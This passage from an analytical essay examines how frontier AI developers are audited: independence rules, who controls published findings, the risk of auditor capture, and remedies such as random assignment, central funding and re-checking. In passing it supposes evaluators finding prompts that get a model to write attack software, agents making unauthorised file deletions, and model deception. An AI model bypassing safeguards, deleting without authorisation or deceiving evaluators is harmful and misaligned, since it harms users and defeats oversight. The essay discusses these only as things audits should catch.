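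Under the timetable, the companies hire auditors up to a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will also have little for the committee to read in January, because even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues propose takes weeks. At its first meetings, the committee may have to rely largely on what managers report.

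TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and stressed the need for standards for auditing their controls. Developers should have a say in those standards because they know their own systems best, but if they write the standards alone, they will decide what counts as their own failure.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the promise, one with a thorough audit and the other with a narrow one by the firm that designed its controls. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors, but she is right about the gap. For example, OpenAI could argue that the agreements it had already signed with four outside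 assessors satisfy the accord, and the dates announced in December wouldn't settle whether it was right.

The accord, which Trump called morally binding, also sets no legal penalty for breaking a promise. A federal regulator might be able to treat a false public claim of compliance as deceptive advertising, but a company that admitted it was late would probably face only embarrassment.

### Who decides what the public reads

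In California, the auditor must give the report to the developer. A developer with a bad report may prefer to keep it private, as some New York employers did with their bias audits. Illinois avoids this by making developers publish the audit, though they may redact parts of it.

Nobody has settled the rules for evaluators inside the companies. According to a columnist in Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, Amodei has argued for letting evaluators publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI has called for "editorial independence".

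These positions sound almost identical. The columnist complains that neither company wants outsiders to decide what the public learns, which seems unfair to Amodei if he means what he says. But both phrases are open to interpretation. Someone has to decide which findings are "key" under Amodei's formula, and editorial independence could protect an evaluator's wording without giving her any right to publish. In the Hugging Face investigation, the outsiders wrote their own conclusions, but OpenAI could remove non-public information before publication. A contract specifying who decides on each deletion would be more useful than either phrase.

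The columnist proposes letting the company correct errors, supply more evidence and point out details that would help an attacker, while an independent reviewer with security expertise decides what to withhold. The public version would still state the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and the existence of any serious disagreement.

If an evaluator finds a sequence of prompts that makes a model write working attack software, she should leave the prompts out of her published report because they would help criminals. Reporting that the safeguards failed in, say, eight of 20 attempts would mostly embarrass the company. The company might object that even this encourages attackers, but as with incident reports, that risk justifies delaying publication rather than keeping the result secret permanently.

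### Capture and the shortage of auditors

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, warned in a September paper that outside assessment of AI could suffer from capture, in which overseers come to serve the industry they oversee. It also warned of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. The CDT added that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. For example, a developer could pass every audit of cyberattack risk while its model unfairly rejected loan applicants.

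The worry that audit costs will shield large developers from smaller competitors depends on who has to comply. A $600,000 audit is a small cost for any developer that must have one in Illinois. It would take 12% of the revenue of a start-up earning $5 million, but Illinois exempts such companies. The worry is more serious if customers or insurers begin to demand the same audit from everyone.

Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the paper, directs the CDT's AI Governance Lab and used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta. She argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and points to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. The Indonesian and Brazilian experiments support her, since audits worked there when officials feared voters or the courts, whereas the Pentagon has failed nine audits and kept its budget. For AI developers,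 the other tools could include a deadline for fixing a fault, or a regulator's power to delay a release until someone has confirmed the fix. None of the schemes in force attaches these consequences to an auditor's finding.

Supporters of the current arrangements reply that few people outside the industry are qualified to audit AI developers. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told California's legislators that AI auditing was still developing and audits were expensive, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for a developer, own shares in one or hope to join one. Very strict independence rules would exclude much of the available talent, at least at first.

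That is a fair argument against banning everyone with industry experience, but a weaker one for letting a developer choose any auditor it likes. Some of the work also needs more common skills. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while auditors from other fields know how to examine controls and evidence. In a mixed team, an accountant could trace who approved a release while a machine-learning researcher tests the model. The American accountants' association, AICPA, has begun to combine its established audits of companies' controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Such work will train more auditors, but they will need some time to learn to test a leading developer's unreleased models.

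### What Gujarat's remedies would change

The experiment in Gujarat assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, re-checked their readings and rewarded accuracy. California, Illinois and the voluntary schemes adopt none of these remedies, and Broadband Breakfast's account of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention them. California's register looks more like the system that failed in Gujarat, because both require auditors to have qualifications and can stop them from working if they file false reports.

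A central pool would be the easiest to set up, since a compulsory fee already funds American audit regulation. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise $250,000 from a developer earning $500 million and $25 million from one earning $50 billion. A moderate audit costs $1 million or somewhat more, so the levy would more than cover both companies' audits, with the larger company subsidising the smaller one's. The pool could also buy computing time, so evaluators would no longer have to ask the developer for it.

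Random assignment is harder with so few auditors. If California credentialed five verifiers and two had sold services to a developer, the agency could draw only from the other three. It would have to appoint the chosen firm for several years, because learning how a frontier developer works takes months. The draw might also pick a cybersecurity firm when the main concern was deception by the model, so the agency could draw a lead auditor and let that firm hire specialists. Even a draw among three firms would stop the developer from dropping a strict auditor, as X did when it replaced the firm that audited it under Europe's platform law.

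Re-checking suits some AI audits better than financial ones, because a developer can keep an old model for another test. The auditor who reported no unauthorised deletions in 300 trials concluded that the agent's failure rate was below 1%. A second team could draw 60 of her tasks at random and run them again on the same version for about $120 in computing. Three or more failures would cast doubt on her conclusion, because they would occur only about 2% of the time if the true rate were 1%. The second team would need the original model, settings and tools, so the law would have to make developers preserve all three.

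Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest remedy to copy, because some of their findings can't be checked against a correct answer. A second team can re-measure how often an agent deletes files, but not whether a safety chief has real authority. A regulator could hide known faults in a test model and pay more to the auditors who found them. Auditors might then become very good at finding planted faults but miss unfamiliar ones, just as the lie detectors trained by Goyal and colleagues missed new kinds of lie.
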